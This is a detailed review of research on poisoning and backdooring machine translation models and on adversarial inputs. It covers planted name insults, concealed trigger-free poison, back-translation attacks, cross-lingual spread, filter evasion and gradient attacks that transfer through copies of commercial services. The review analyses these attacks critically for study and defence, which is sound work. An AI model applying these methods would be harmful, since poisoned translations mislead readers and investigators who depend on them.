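Chen and colleagues also ran one of the few poisoning tests of omission, using a name to cut translations short. They replaced the planted insult with an end-of-sentence marker and poisoned 0.2% of the English–German corpus, or about 9,000 pairs. When "Brunson" was the second word of a tweet, the translation stopped at exactly that point in 88% of cases, compared with 53% when it was the fourth word and 0% when it was the first.

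None of these tests changed one person's name into another's, which is arguably the most useful error for somebody who wants to mislead an investigator. The attacks added something to a name, replaced it with an insult or cut the sentence off. The tests also used German, Czech and English, which share an alphabet, so a system can usually translate a surname correctly by copying it. A system that translates from Arabic or Chinese has to work out a spelling, so it may learn the correct translation less firmly, which would make it easier for an attacker to change. This is only a guess, since the experiments did not cover such languages.

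The choice of toxin made less difference. Xu and colleagues tried ten adjectives in front of "immigrants", five flattering (such as "honest" and "courageous") and five unflattering (such as "cheap" and "unskilled"), with 32 poisoned pairs each. Both kinds worked about equally well. Adjectives that were rarer in the training data tended to work better, with a correlation of −0.47 between frequency and success. The researchers suggest that a system learns a rare word mostly from the poisoned pairs, so it associates the word with the trigger. This is plausible, but with only ten words, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

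### Do better systems resist better?

Better translation systems may be more vulnerable to poisoning. Xu and colleagues gave the same poison to three types of system: a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word; a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words; and a Transformer, which can relate every word to every other and which most later systems use. The Transformer translated best, scoring 29.6 BLEU against 26.9 for the convolutional network and 25.2 for the recurrent one. It was also the most vulnerable at every level of poisoning, and the recurrent network was the least.

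Chen and colleagues also found the Transformer easier to poison than the convolutional network. With 0.02% poison, the insult appeared in 88% of the Transformer's translations of tweets but only 55% of the convolutional network's. Size doesn't explain the difference in Xu and colleagues' test, because their Transformer had the fewest parameters of the three designs. A system that needs fewer examples to learn correct translations presumably also needs fewer to learn planted ones. If so, switching to a better model would not protect against this kind of attack. But these comparisons cover only designs from 2017 or earlier.

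### Poisoning the base model or the fine-tuning

When an organisation fine-tunes a base model, an attacker has two training sets to aim at. Xu and colleagues tested each one separately.

The researchers first poisoned the base model by training it on the talks with 2 to 8,192 poisoned pairs for "immigrant". They then fine-tuned it on about 361,000 pairs of news commentary that contained only correct translations of the word. The planted error almost disappeared, with average success at most 3% and close to zero for most amounts of clean data. This is encouraging because earlier research had found that backdoors in text classifiers can survive fine-tuning, although the attacker in that work could adjust the model's parameters and knew the fine-tuning data.

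The 3% figure may be misleading. It averages 13 levels of poisoning, and the lowest levels would have achieved little even without fine-tuning. If only the most heavily poisoned model still made the error after fine-tuning, the attack's success rate on that model could have been as high as 39%. The fine-tuning set was also nearly twice the size of the base training set, whereas in practice it is usually much smaller.

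The small system also forgot a great deal during fine-tuning, including things it should have retained. When the new data contained four or fewer clean pairs for "immigrant", the fine-tuned system could not produce the word at all, with or without "illegal" in front of it. The attack succeeded most often with eight clean pairs, when the system had relearned the word but had too few examples to suppress the toxin. A large base model is unlikely to forget a common word so easily, but it might retain a planted error just as well. Xu and colleagues did not test this by poisoning a large base model and then fine-tuning it on clean data.

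Poisoning the fine-tuning data was far more effective. The researchers took the published, unpoisoned version of the system that had won the 2019 competition and fine-tuned it on the talks with 32 poisoned pairs added. "Immigrant" then came out as "illegal immigrant" nearly 80% of the time. When they poisoned a system of the same design from the start of its training, 2,048 pairs produced the error only 53% of the time. The base model's training data must have included thousands of correct translations of "immigrant", but they gave little protection. In the smaller experiments, too, clean pairs did less to prevent the error when they were in the base training data than when they were mixed in with the poisoned pairs.

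Both results occur because fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to fit the newest data and overwrites much of what it had learned about a particular word, whether right or wrong. The most recent training data therefore has the most influence.

Other researchers have not always found fine-tuning easier to poison than training from scratch. Chen and colleagues achieved 90% success with 0.02% poison when they trained a system from scratch, but only 31% when they fine-tuned a clean model on the same poisoned data. They explain that the name and the insult were both new to the clean model, and that the fine-tuning was too short for it to learn both. With ten times as much poison, success rose to 77%. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) found little difference between the two methods in a multilingual system, with success rates of 40%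 and 39% in the main test of replaced words. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how long the fine-tuning lasts and whether the model already knows the words involved.

An attacker needs fewer sentence pairs to poison fine-tuning data than base training data, but inserting them is harder. A page on the public web may end up in many base training sets, whereas fine-tuning data often comes from an organisation's own archive or a specialised collection. Getting 32 chosen sentences into it may require an insider, a supplier or a good guess about which collection the organisation will use.

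### Poison that does not mention the trigger

An ordinary poisoned pair contains both the trigger and the toxin, which makes it easy to find once somebody notices the error. A developer whose system translates the German word *Eiskaffee* ("iced coffee") as "hot coffee" can search the training data for *Eiskaffee* and delete the bad pairs. In 2020 Wallace and colleagues tried to defeat that search by making poisoned pairs that don't contain the trigger.

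They worked with 160,239 German–English pairs, also from transcribed talks. For comparison, they first made an open version of the attack, with 50 hand-edited pairs in which *Eiskaffee* appears in the German and "hot coffee" in the English. They tested each system on 36 German sentences of their own and read the translations themselves. The attack always succeeded when the training set contained more than 30 of the open pairs.

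For the concealed version, the researchers started from the same 50 pairs and had a program replace fragments of words until the trigger and the toxin were gone. In one pair, *Eiskaffee* became the meaningless "abgrabaffee" and "hot coffee" became "home coffee". In their experiments on other language tasks, the poison could not contain any part of the trigger, but in translation they allowed the word "coffee". A search for *Eiskaffee* or "hot coffee" would find none of the concealed pairs, although a search for all mentions of coffee might find some.

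Such a pair can work because a training example influences a system only through the small changes it makes to the parameters. Two sentence pairs that look quite different can change the parameters in similar ways. The attacker looks for pairs that contain no trace of the trigger but still make "hot coffee" a more probable translation of *Eiskaffee*. Wallace and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

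choose D_poison to minimise L_adv(θ*), where θ* minimises L_train(D_clean ∪ D_poison; θ)

The inner problem is the victim's normal training, which finds the parameters θ* that minimize the error L_train on the clean and poisoned data together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses poisoned pairs to minimize a different error, L_adv, which is large when the trained system assigns a low probability to "hot coffee" as a translation of *Eiskaffee*. Solving this exactly would require training a complete system for every candidate set of poisoned pairs, so the researchers estimated the effect of a single training step and used that estimate to decide which fragments to replace.

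The estimate requires gradients, which measure how a small change to the text or the parameters would alter the result. Calculating them requires access to a model's internals. Wallace and colleagues calculated them on several models they had trained themselves, then tested the poison on new systems trained from different random starting points. But the new systems had the same design as the models used to create the poison, and the researchers acknowledge that a real attacker would need some knowledge of the victim's design and data. They argue that the design is easy to guess because Transformers are standard in translation.

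Xu et al. and Wang et al. both class the method as a white-box attack. That label is a little too strong, since the attacker never sees the victim's parameters, but the method does require far more than publishing altered translations.

The concealed version was also much weaker. It began to work with more than 50 poisoned pairs, and with 150 it succeeded in about 15 of the 36 test sentences, or just over 40%. The open version succeeded every time with about a fifth as many pairs. The researchers reached 150 by repeating their pairs in the training set, but the makers of web corpora such as HPLT remove repeated pairs. This might leave the attacker with about 50 different pairs, too few to have much effect in this experiment.

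The hidden pairs still stand out because they contain words that don't exist, and Wallace and colleagues did not test whether they would survive a filter. Chen and colleagues add that the trigger and the toxin had to be close in meaning, which limits what an attacker can do. The other error in the 2020 experiment, translating "beef burger" as "fish burger", also involves two phrases close in meaning. Turning a minister's name into an unrelated one might be considerably harder.

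Researchers have since found better ways to conceal poison in the training data of models that only continue text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters to give a particular response to a secret prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the text. Their purpose was defensive, since a dataset's owner could use the secret to prove that somebody had trained on it.

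That goal is easier to achieve than a mistranslation. Bouaziz and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the secret word was among the model's 20 most probable continuations, whereas an attack on a translation system succeeds only if the toxin is probable enough to appear in the output. The secret prompts were also long strings of random fragments rather than phrases that people use, and the attacker still had to know the model's design and how it splits words. No later study seems to have tested concealed poisoning on a translation system.

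## Must the attacker control translations in the targeted language pair?

The attacks described so far all planted altered translations in the targeted language pair, but an attacker can also plant an error without supplying any translations in that pair. The attacker can publish text in a single language, which the developer's back-translation then turns into poisoned sentence pairs, or can poison a less closely checked language pair in a system that translates many languages. Both methods have worked in experiments, though they generally need more text or succeed less often than altering the translations directly.

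### When back-translation drops a word

If a developer back-translates an English sentence containing "reprobate Albert Einstein" to train a German-to-English system, what the system learns from that sentence depends on the machine-generated German translation.

| Machine-made German | English side of the training pair | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the name and the insult | "reprobate Albert Einstein" | A correct translation |
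| Contains the name only | "reprobate Albert Einstein" | To add the insult to the name |

If the machine-translated German leaves out the insult, the sentence pair is poisoned, even though the attacker wrote only English. Training treats the English sentence as the correct translation because only the German came from a machine.

In 2021 Wang and colleagues tested two attacks that exploit this. In the plain version, they added a word to a name in ordinary English sentences and left it to chance whether back-translation would drop the word. In the selective version, they first ran the altered sentences through an English-to-German system and retained only those whose German translation kept the name but dropped the added word. Few sentences passed, so they used a language model to generate more like the ones that did.

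Translation systems drop words often enough for this to work. Two commercial translators usually dropped "reprobate" from a sentence in which it stood between "Nobel Prize" and "Albert Einstein". The researchers suggest that systems translate familiar phrases like these confidently and tend to skip a word between them.

The plain version can have some effect even when back-translation is accurate. The model predicts each word partly from the words it has already produced, so many examples of "reprobate Albert Einstein" make that sequence more probable in general. This would explain why the toxin worked better after the name than before it, since the name then always comes just before the toxin and provides a consistent cue.

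### A thousand sentences in a small training set

Wang and colleagues trained a German-to-English system on about 200,000 sentence pairs from transcribed talks and 200,000 English news sentences. For each attack, they added 1,024 poisoned English sentences and tested the system on German sentences that mention the target. The table's second column counts how often the target appears across both kinds of clean text. The third column is an estimate based on the share of plain sentences that passed the selection test.

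| Planted phrase | Clean examples of the target | Plain sentences that became poisoned pairs | Success, plain version | Success, selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "madman Van Gogh" | 14 | about 199 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| "dopey Albert Einstein" | 21 | about 70 | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| "wholesome cigarette" | 77 | about 17 | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| "flat earth" | 342 | about 32 | 2.6% | 40.1% |

Selection made a large difference only for "earth", mostly because of the ratio of poisoned to clean pairs. For "Van Gogh", back-translation dropped the insult from only one plain sentence in five, but the resulting poisoned pairs still outnumbered the clean examples 14 to one. For "earth", 32 pairs lost the word "flat", compared with 342 clean examples. Selection turned all 1,024 sentences into poisoned pairs, which outnumbered the clean ones three to one.

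"Cigarette" doesn't fit this explanation, since 17 poisoned pairs succeeded more than half the time against 77 clean examples. The other thousand sentences, in which the German did include a word for "wholesome", must have helped. "Wholesome" appears only four times in the clean data, compared with 293 times for "flat", so the system had little other evidence about where "wholesome" belongs.

For "Albert Einstein", the selective version did 18 percentage points worse. The selected sentences may have repeated the same few phrases, so that the system learned the insult in fewer contexts, or the difference may be chance variation between the two training runs. Selection doesn't always help when the attacker can plant a thousand sentences and the name is rare.

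Selection matters more when the attacker has fewer sentences. With 64, the plain version succeeded less than 10% of the time in every test, while the selective version still had some success. Xu and colleagues needed only 32 altered translations to attack names, including Einstein's, in a training set of about the same size. The two experiments used different insults and test sentences, but an attacker who can't control the translation evidently needs much more text.

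How well the attack works also depends on the word chosen. The researchers tried 12 words with Einstein's name, using 128 plain sentences for each. The words that back-translation dropped most often tended to work best. "Dopey" was the least effective of the 12, so the table may understate how well this attack can work on a name.

### Five million sentences, and a different back-translator

To test a larger system, Wang and colleagues trained on five million German–English pairs and five million English news sentences. Adding 1,024 plain sentences about "dopey Albert Einstein" now produced the insult only 0.7% of the time. The selective version had a noticeable effect from 256 sentences. With 1,024, or 0.02% of the English text, it succeeded 43% of the time, even though the researchers had repeated the human-translated pairs eight times in training to weaken the attack. General quality did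 not suffer. The poisoned system scored 33.5 BLEU, against 33.1 for a clean one.

Einstein's name appears 724 times in the clean part of this larger dataset and 21 times in that of the small one. If back-translation again dropped the insult from about 7% of the plain sentences, the attacker had about 70 poisoned pairs against 724 clean examples. Selection raised the 70 to about 1,000. The plain version therefore mainly threatens names rare in the training data, and an attacker who targets a well-known name in a large dataset has to use selection.

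To select sentences, the attacker has to predict what the developer's English-to-German system will leave out. An outsider normally has no access to that system, so the researchers also tried selecting sentences with other systems. A weaker one, trained on the small dataset, made the attack less successful. Google Translate worked nearly as well as the developer's system. The researchers say that an attacker who targets a commercial service can probably use the same company's translator in the opposite direction.

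This prediction may be harder now because developers have more systems to choose from, and some combine several. For Meta's recent system, Alastruey and colleagues back-translated with both NLLB, a dedicated translation model, and their own trained version of Llama 3. It isn't known whether such different models drop the same words.

The attack is also limited because it relies on the back-translator leaving out a word. It can add a word to a name, as all the 2021 attacks did, but it isn't suited to replacing one name with another. If an attacker publishes English sentences that name Doctor Kessler where Doctor Keller belongs, back-translation will normally produce German sentences about Kessler, and the resulting pairs will be correct translations. To turn Keller into Kessler, the attacker would need a back-translator that already confuses the two.

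### Back-translation in current systems

Back-translation is still used, including with large language models. Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, adapted a three-billion-parameter model to Swahili and to Odia, a language of eastern India. For each language, they had 1,000 human-translated pairs, plus 40,000 sentences in English and 40,000 in that language. On tests of translation into the two languages, using the same kind of material, back-translation scored 7.7 to 16.4 XCOMET points higher than continuing to train the model on the extra text.

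Bathla and colleagues argue that the method works because the human-written sentence is always the target, so the machine's mistakes enter training only as input. When they instead trained a model on its own translations, 99% of its supposed Odia output contained no Odia script after three rounds. Using the human sentence as the target protects a system against machine errors, but it also exposes the system to attackers.

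An attacker has to write in the language the victims read, which affects how difficult the attack is. *BYOL* (2026) describes a system for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. For translation into Inuktitut, its developers back-translated 70,000 Inuktitut sentences from FineWeb2, a large web collection. For translation into English, they used 497,500 English sentences from several sources, including the instruction site WikiHow. Someone who wanted to mislead English readers would have to plant text in the much larger English collection. Poisoning the Inuktitut text would mislead only people who read Inuktitut.

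Filters may catch some of these pairs. Meta's software measures how similar in meaning each sentence is to its machine translation and rejects pairs below a threshold. After this and other checks, Alastruey and colleagues kept about 30% of the sentences in the best-resourced languages and about 70% in the low-resource ones. A translation that has lost an insult is slightly less similar to the original, so the filter might reject it. But the change is only one word, and nobody seems to have published a test of the attack against such a filter.

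In back-translation, the attacker's own sentence enters the training set word for word, and the machine supplies only its translation. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) therefore offers limited reassurance when it reports that less than 0.1% of the training data generated by poisoned language models contained the poison. In that study, the attacker had no control over developers' questions to the models, and those questions rarely touched on the poisoned subject.

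### How poison spreads from one language pair to another

Developers often train a single model to translate between many languages, with one set of parameters and one vocabulary of word fragments for all of them. A tag attached to each sentence specifies the language. This sharing helps languages with little text. Malay and Indonesian, for example, have many words in common, so a model that learns a word from Indonesian sentences can also use it for Malay.

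In their 2024 study of multilingual systems, Wang and colleagues describe the probability of translating a source word s as a target word t as

p(t | s, c, l)

where c is the context and l is the language tag. Normally the context and the tag help the model decide which translation to use. Enough poisoned pairs strengthen the direct link between s and t until the model largely ignores the other two. The toxin can then appear whenever the trigger does, even if the sentence is in another language or the user wants a translation into a different one.

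The researchers tested this on a system for English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil, trained on 98.78 million sentence pairs. They poisoned only the Malay–Javanese data, which had 430,000 pairs, and tried to corrupt translation from Indonesian into English, which had 54 million. They tried to cause eight errors at once, including changing "Einstein" to "Dopey Einstein", "Ford" to "Tesla", 13 to 73, and the Indonesian word for "slingshot" to "snowfall".

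They report 1,024 poisoned pairs in total, or about 0.001% of the corpus. Elsewhere they put the share at less than 0.01%, so they may have used 1,024 pairs for each of the eight errors, which would be 0.008% of the corpus in total.

The table shows the results for three ways of making the poisoned pairs. The success rates are averages for systems trained from scratch.

| Alteration | Malay to Javanese | Indonesian to Javanese | Indonesian to English |
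|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the trigger and the toxin into unrelated pairs | 17.7% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Replace the correct translation of the trigger | 39.8% | 34.3% | 13.3% |
| Label poisoned Indonesian–English pairs as Malay–Javanese | 27.4% | 16.7% | 19.9% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the highest figure for Indonesian to English, about 20%, which came from Indonesian–English pairs labelled as a different language pair. Such mistakes are common in web corpora, so a mislabelled pair might well go unnoticed. But these pairs are effectively poisoned Indonesian–English translations, so they are weak evidence that an error can spread from one language to another. The 13% to 14% from genuine Malay–Javanese pairs is better evidence. At that rate, the error would appear in about one in seven sentences that contain the trigger.

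When the researchers fine-tuned an existing multilingual model instead, success in Indonesian-to-English translation was between 13% and 17%.

In a separate test with ten errors, adding more poisoned sentence pairs kept raising the success rate in Malay–Javanese, but the rate stayed between 20% and 30% in language pairs that didn't involve Javanese. The 54 million Indonesian–English sentence pairs presumably continue to supply correct translations however much poison the other language pair contains.

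Developers of multilingual systems often show a model its smaller language pairs more frequently than their size would warrant, so that the large ones don't crowd them out. A common method, which this system used, makes the sampling rate of a language pair with n sentences proportional to

n^(1/T)

With T = 1, each language pair is sampled in proportion to its size, and Indonesian–English would come up about 126 times as often as Malay–Javanese. The researchers used T = 1.5, which reduces the ratio to about 25. Poisoned Malay–Javanese examples therefore get about five times as much exposure, relative to Indonesian–English, as they would with T = 1.

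Sampling a small language more often makes poison more effective in that language, but apparently does little to spread the error to others. When the researchers sampled all language pairs equally often, the attack was strongest in Malay–Javanese and weakest in Indonesian–English.

### Names and numbers that look the same everywhere

Results differ greatly between triggers, which the averages don't show. To compare types of word, Wang and colleagues tested ten errors of each type, inserting the trigger and the toxin into unrelated Malay–Javanese pairs. They used more poison for this test and give the total as 4,096 pairs.

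| Type of trigger | Success, Malay to Javanese | Success, Indonesian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian noun that differs from the Malay one | not measured | 32.0% |
| Noun that is the same in both languages | 84.3% | 19.3% |
| Indonesian adjective that differs from the Malay one | not measured | 19.0% |
| Adjective that is the same in both languages | 60.2% | 10.7% |
| Nonsense word | 90.9% | 10.2% |
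| Number with a changed digit | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| Number with something added | 57.8% | 0.3% |

Words found only in Indonesian spread errors better than words shared by several languages. The researchers attribute this to shared words having more correct examples across the corpus, which compete with the poison. They add that an unfamiliar word changes the model's parameters more because it differs more from what the model has already learned.

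The earlier averages for translation from Indonesian cover all eight errors, while those for translation from Malay leave out the two whose triggers are not used in Malay. Those two errors may account for much of the apparent spread to English.

Numbers were the most resistant to poisoning. When languages share an alphabet, the training data contains many examples in which a number is copied unchanged, and a few thousand poisoned pairs seldom stop the system from copying. In one published exception, three of 307 passengers died in the Indonesian source, but the English translation has 300 passengers.

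Wang and colleagues extend the explanation to names, which usually have similar spellings in languages that share an alphabet. This is plausible, but they report separate success rates only for numbers. The two names in the main experiment, Einstein and Ford, are also famous. A rare name has few correct examples in any language, so it may be less well protected.

### Poison in Tamil

The attack was much more successful with Tamil, which has its own script. The researchers poisoned the Tamil–Javanese data, which had only about 70,000 sentence pairs, with ten errors. Five of the triggers were famous people's names written in Tamil letters, such as Isaac Newton and Stephen Hawking. The others included the Tamil words for "vaccine" and "tea".

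The attack's success rate reached nearly 90% for translation from Tamil into Javanese. It was also about 62% from Tamil into English and Indonesian, although Wang and colleagues had not tampered with either of those pairs. The attack did not affect English-to-Indonesian translation, and it only slightly affected other translations from languages in the Latin alphabet. A name in Tamil letters appears only in Tamil text, so examples from the other five languages neither weaken the poison nor are affected by it.

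An analyst who reads Tamil sources in English would therefore be more exposed than one who reads Indonesian sources. The result also somewhat supports the idea that names are easier to corrupt when a system has to convert them from another script. In one published example, a Tamil report that at least 62 people died in an accident became an English sentence with 62,300 dead.

The Tamil system was weak, however. It was trained on about two million Tamil–English pairs, and the published examples of its output are poor. In one, a sentence about an investigation in the city of Madurai was translated as saying that a team "continued to stand up in the wine". A system that translates Tamil well might resist the poison better, and readers would have more reason to trust its output.

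### Filters that favour the poison

Wang and colleagues also checked whether standard filters would have removed their Malay–Javanese pairs. One filter estimated how likely each sentence was to be in its labelled language. The other used LASER, a tool for mining parallel sentences, to score how well the two sentences in each pair matched. Each filter discarded the lowest-scoring 20% of pairs, so an average pair had an 80% chance of surviving it.

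| Alteration | Survived the language filter | Survived the similarity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and toxin inserted into unrelated pairs | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| Correct translation of the trigger replaced | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Indonesian–English pairs with the wrong label | 50.7% | 99.99% |

In four of the six cases, poisoned sentence pairs were clearly more likely than average pairs to survive filtering, so filtering would have increased their share of the data. However, the language filter removed about half of the mislabelled pairs. These were the easiest to catch, but the method that used them had the highest success rate in Indonesian-to-English translation.

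The poisoned pairs did well because the genuine data was poor. Much of it consists of fragments such as software menu items. The researchers had too few real sentences containing their triggers, so for two of the three methods they used GPT-3.5, a large language model from OpenAI, to write new ones. These were simpler and cleaner than the genuine data. Even inserting random words often raised a pair's similarity score, though this rarely happened in Indonesian–English, where the genuine data was better.

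A shortage of text therefore hinders the attacker less than it seems, but it seriously hinders the defender. The same group's earlier defence, a filter that detects unusual word alignments, needs a good language model, which few low-resource languages have.

Quality checks on the finished system would have shown little sign of the poisoning. Indonesian-to-English translation scored between 33.6 and 33.9 BLEU with poison and 33.7 without. The mislabelled pairs visibly lowered only the Malay-to-Javanese score, from 16.0 to 11.2. The average over all translation directions stayed at 20.6, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop.

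Human ratings barely changed either. A native Malay speaker and a native Indonesian speaker each rated 50 translations from English into their own language on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Translation | Accuracy, clean system | Accuracy, poisoned system | Fluency, clean system | Fluency, poisoned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Malay | 7.7 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| English to Indonesian | 7.4 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

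With one rater per language, differences this small mean little. The ratings cover translation out of English, whereas the attack targeted translation into English. They show that the poisoned system was still generally usable, but not that a reader would overlook a planted error.

### No test on a truly low-resource language

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated either attack on a larger multilingual translation system or on a truly low-resource language. The 2021 experiment used German. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Malay–Javanese isn't actually very low-resource, and Javanese appears in about five million of their sentence pairs. By contrast, Alastruey and colleagues call a language extremely low-resource when it has fewer than 40,000 parallel documents, and many of the languages in Meta's system have fewer.

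A system with hundreds of languages could be more or less vulnerable than one with six. An attacker would have many more poorly checked language pairs to poison, but the system's training data would also contain more correct examples of any word or name that several languages share. Experiments on large language models doing other tasks have had mixed results. *TuBA* (2024) reports that backdoors spread to several other languages with over 90% success, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found no spread in a simplified retest on other models.

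## Can altered text or sound mislead a system that was trained honestly?

A translation system trained on clean data is still vulnerable to adversarial inputs. An attacker who writes or edits the source text can search for small changes that the trained system mistranslates. Researchers have used such changes to make systems insert a chosen word, drop one, or skip a whole sentence. Some of the published success rates are too high, and the strongest results usually depend on full access to the model.

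### How gradients point to a damaging change

Suppose an attacker wants the word "psychopath" to appear in the English translation of a German sentence about a therapist. They first need a measure of how far the system is from producing it:

L(x) = −log P(chosen word | x)

Here x is the source sentence, and the loss L is larger when the chosen word is less probable. The attacker wants the edit to x that lowers L the most.

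Testing every possible edit would take a long time. In a language with 60 characters, a sentence of 100 characters has 5,900 possible single-character replacements, and the system would have to process each one. The gradient offers a shortcut. It gives the slope of L for every character that could stand at every position, meaning how quickly the loss would rise or fall if the input moved slightly towards that character. In 2018 Ebrahimi and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing character a with character b as

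change in L ≈ (slope for b) − (slope for a)

To get all the slopes, the attacker runs the model once forwards to calculate the loss and once backwards to trace how each character contributed to it. The attacker can then rank all 5,900 replacements, along with insertions, deletions and swaps, apply the most promising edit and repeat.

The ranking is only approximate, because a slope describes the effect of a tiny change and replacing a letter is a large one. When the researchers changed one character in every word of the German test sentences, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.61. Even so, an attacker using gradients changed an average of 1.9 German characters to remove a chosen word from the English translation, compared with 6.5 for an attacker making random changes.

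One of these edits, misspelling "Auguste" as "Afuiguste", changed the woman's name to "Rutgers" in the English translation. But the system was weak even without the attack. It had translated the unaltered name as "Augustine", moved the story from Frankfurt to France and got the year wrong.

### Why one chosen word is harder than any error

An attacker who will accept any bad translation has many ways to succeed. A German-to-English system in the 2018 experiments scored about 32 BLEU on normal text. Replacing one random character in every word reduced the score to about 7, and using gradients to choose the replacements reduced it to 4.5.

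An attacker who wants a particular word has to make it more probable at that point in the translation than every other word in the system's English vocabulary, which ranged from 49,000 to 69,000 words in these systems. The attacker must also leave the rest of the translation mostly intact. The difficulty depends on how probable the chosen word was before the attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that attacks aiming for the system's 100th most likely word succeeded less than a tenth as often as attacks aiming for its second most likely word.

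An invented example shows why. Suppose the system gives the correct word a probability of 50%, the runner-up 20% and the 100th word 0.01%. On the logarithmic scale of the loss, the two gaps are

log(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.9

log(0.5 / 0.0001) ≈ 8.5

The second gap is about nine times as large, so the attacker needs many more edits. To turn "competition" into "throwaway", a 100th-ranked word, the attacker had to change the German *Wettbewerb* into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which any German reader would notice.

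This suggests that a wrong name will be easier to force if the system was already fairly likely to produce it, for example because it resembles the right one. That is only a guess, since none of the 2018 attacks was designed to replace one person's name with another chosen name.

### Do the reported success rates hold up?

Later attacks mostly replace words or word fragments, because misspellings are easy to spot. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023), Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues tried to insert a chosen keyword into French and German translations of English news. They attacked Marian models, which are free to download, and assumed full access to them.

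Their method uses the gradient to choose replacement words, favoring those that a language model rates as similar to the originals. At each step it aims for the place in the translation where the keyword is closest to being the most likely word, instead of a place fixed in advance. The researchers tested 1,000 sentences in each language pair, using as the keyword either "war" or a word that the system already ranked second, tenth or 100th.

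| Keyword | Success, English to French | Success, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| "War" | 99.3% | 83.8% |
| 2nd most likely word | 76.1% | 78.6% |
| 10th most likely word | 80.8% | 75.3% |
| 100th most likely word | 85.5% | 80.8% |

The keyword appeared in over 75% of translations in every test. The 100th-ranked word was easier to insert than the second-ranked word, which seems to contradict the 2018 result. The likely reason is that the method changed the source sentences more for the 100th-ranked word. Whenever an attempt failed, it ran again with less emphasis on keeping the altered sentence similar to the original. In the French tests, average similarity fell from 0.91 for second-ranked words to 0.84 for 100th-ranked ones.

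If an attack changes the source sentence enough, the word the attacker wanted may be the correct translation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation*, argue that this makes published success rates largely overestimated. The usual test counts an attack as successful if the keyword appears in the new translation and was absent from a reference translation of the original sentence. This test is valid only if the altered sentence still means the same as the original. But the easiest way to get the Chinese word for "sleeping" into a translation is to put "sleeping" into the English, and the system's correct translation is then counted as a successful attack. Attacks that aim to remove a word have the same problem, because they can delete it from the source.

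To find out how often this happens, Wu and colleagues ran several earlier attacks on an English-to-Chinese system with 1,418 news sentences. They used a bilingual dictionary to identify invalid successes, where the attack had added or deleted the keyword in the source text. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Attack | Goal | Counted as successful | Invalid share of successes | Success without invalid cases |
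|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick | Insert a word | 59.2% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| TextFooler, adapted to use gradients | Remove a word | 84.6% | 60.8% | 33.1% |
| Targeted Flips | Remove a word | 45.6% | 67.7% | 14.7% |
| Random replacement of 30% of the text | Remove a word | 53.9% | 64.1% | 19.4% |

The usual test is lenient. As the last row shows, randomly replacing nearly a third of a sentence counts as a successful targeted attack more than half of the time.

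Wu and colleagues then designed a stricter test, in which the attacker picks a word in the source sentence and may change only the other words. The attack succeeds if the output contains none of the dictionary's translations of the chosen word. The altered sentence should also remain fluent and meaningful. On the same kind of system, the three earlier attacks now succeeded between 33% and 47% of the time, and random replacement succeeded 11% of the time. The researchers' new gradient-based method, designed for this test, reached 73%, and 58% in a larger test with nearly 54,000 examples from web text.

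The vulnerability is real, although the older figures exaggerated it. The new figures may still be somewhat high. People who rated 100 of the new method's altered sentences found only 34% fully meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. A correct translation also counts as an error if it is missing from the dictionary. The stricter test measures only whether the right translation disappears, not whether an attacker can replace it with a particular name, which is harder.

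Wu and colleagues did not rerun the 2023 attack, so their results don't show how much of its 75% would survive. Sadrizadeh and colleagues published an example that offers a hint. The English sentence was about money from a "rescue package", and the keyword was the French *programme*. Seq2Sick inserted the word "Programs" into the English, the flaw that Wu and colleagues describe. The 2023 method avoided this flaw by changing "bureaucracy" to "workforce" at the end of the sentence, which changed the French for the rescue package from *plan de sauvetage* to *programme de sauvetage*.

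That counted as a success, but *programme* is a good translation here. When the keyword is the system's second choice, it will often be a harmless synonym. The results for "war" don't have this problem, although the method could have made some of the source sentences more warlike.

### Reaching a closed system through a copy

These attacks all need gradients. For a closed commercial service, an attacker can get them from a copy. In 2020, Wallace and colleagues trained copies to imitate Google, Bing and Systran. For English to German, they trained each copy on the service's translations of about 4.5 million sentences, which they estimated could cost as little as $10 to collect. The copies scored within 0.6 BLEU of the originals.

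A copy also tends to make the same mistakes as the original. In the researchers' simulation with their own systems, a copy's output matched the original's more closely (69.7 BLEU) than the outputs of two systems trained on identical data from different random starting points matched each other (62.1). An input that fools the copy therefore has a fair chance of fooling the original.

To measure that chance, the researchers ran tests in April 2020 on 200 English sentences, trying to turn one word of each German translation into its opposite. They did not let the attack insert the opposite or its synonyms into the English, which rules out the most obvious kind of false success.

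| Service | Attacks that fooled the copy | Share of those that also fooled the service | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12% | 10% |
| Systran | 77% | 23% | 18% |

An overall success rate of 10% to 19% is low, but an attacker can prepare ten sentences, test them on a public translator, and publish any that work. Someone targeting a private system that they can't query has to publish without knowing whether the attack will work.

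Errors of omission transferred better. The odd string of words that made Bing drop the rest of a text worked in 76 of 100 test sentences. The researchers designed it to work after any sentence, so an attacker could reuse it.

Attacks the researchers developed on the copy carried over to Google about twice as often as those they developed on a similar model trained on public data, which carried over only 8.8% of the time.

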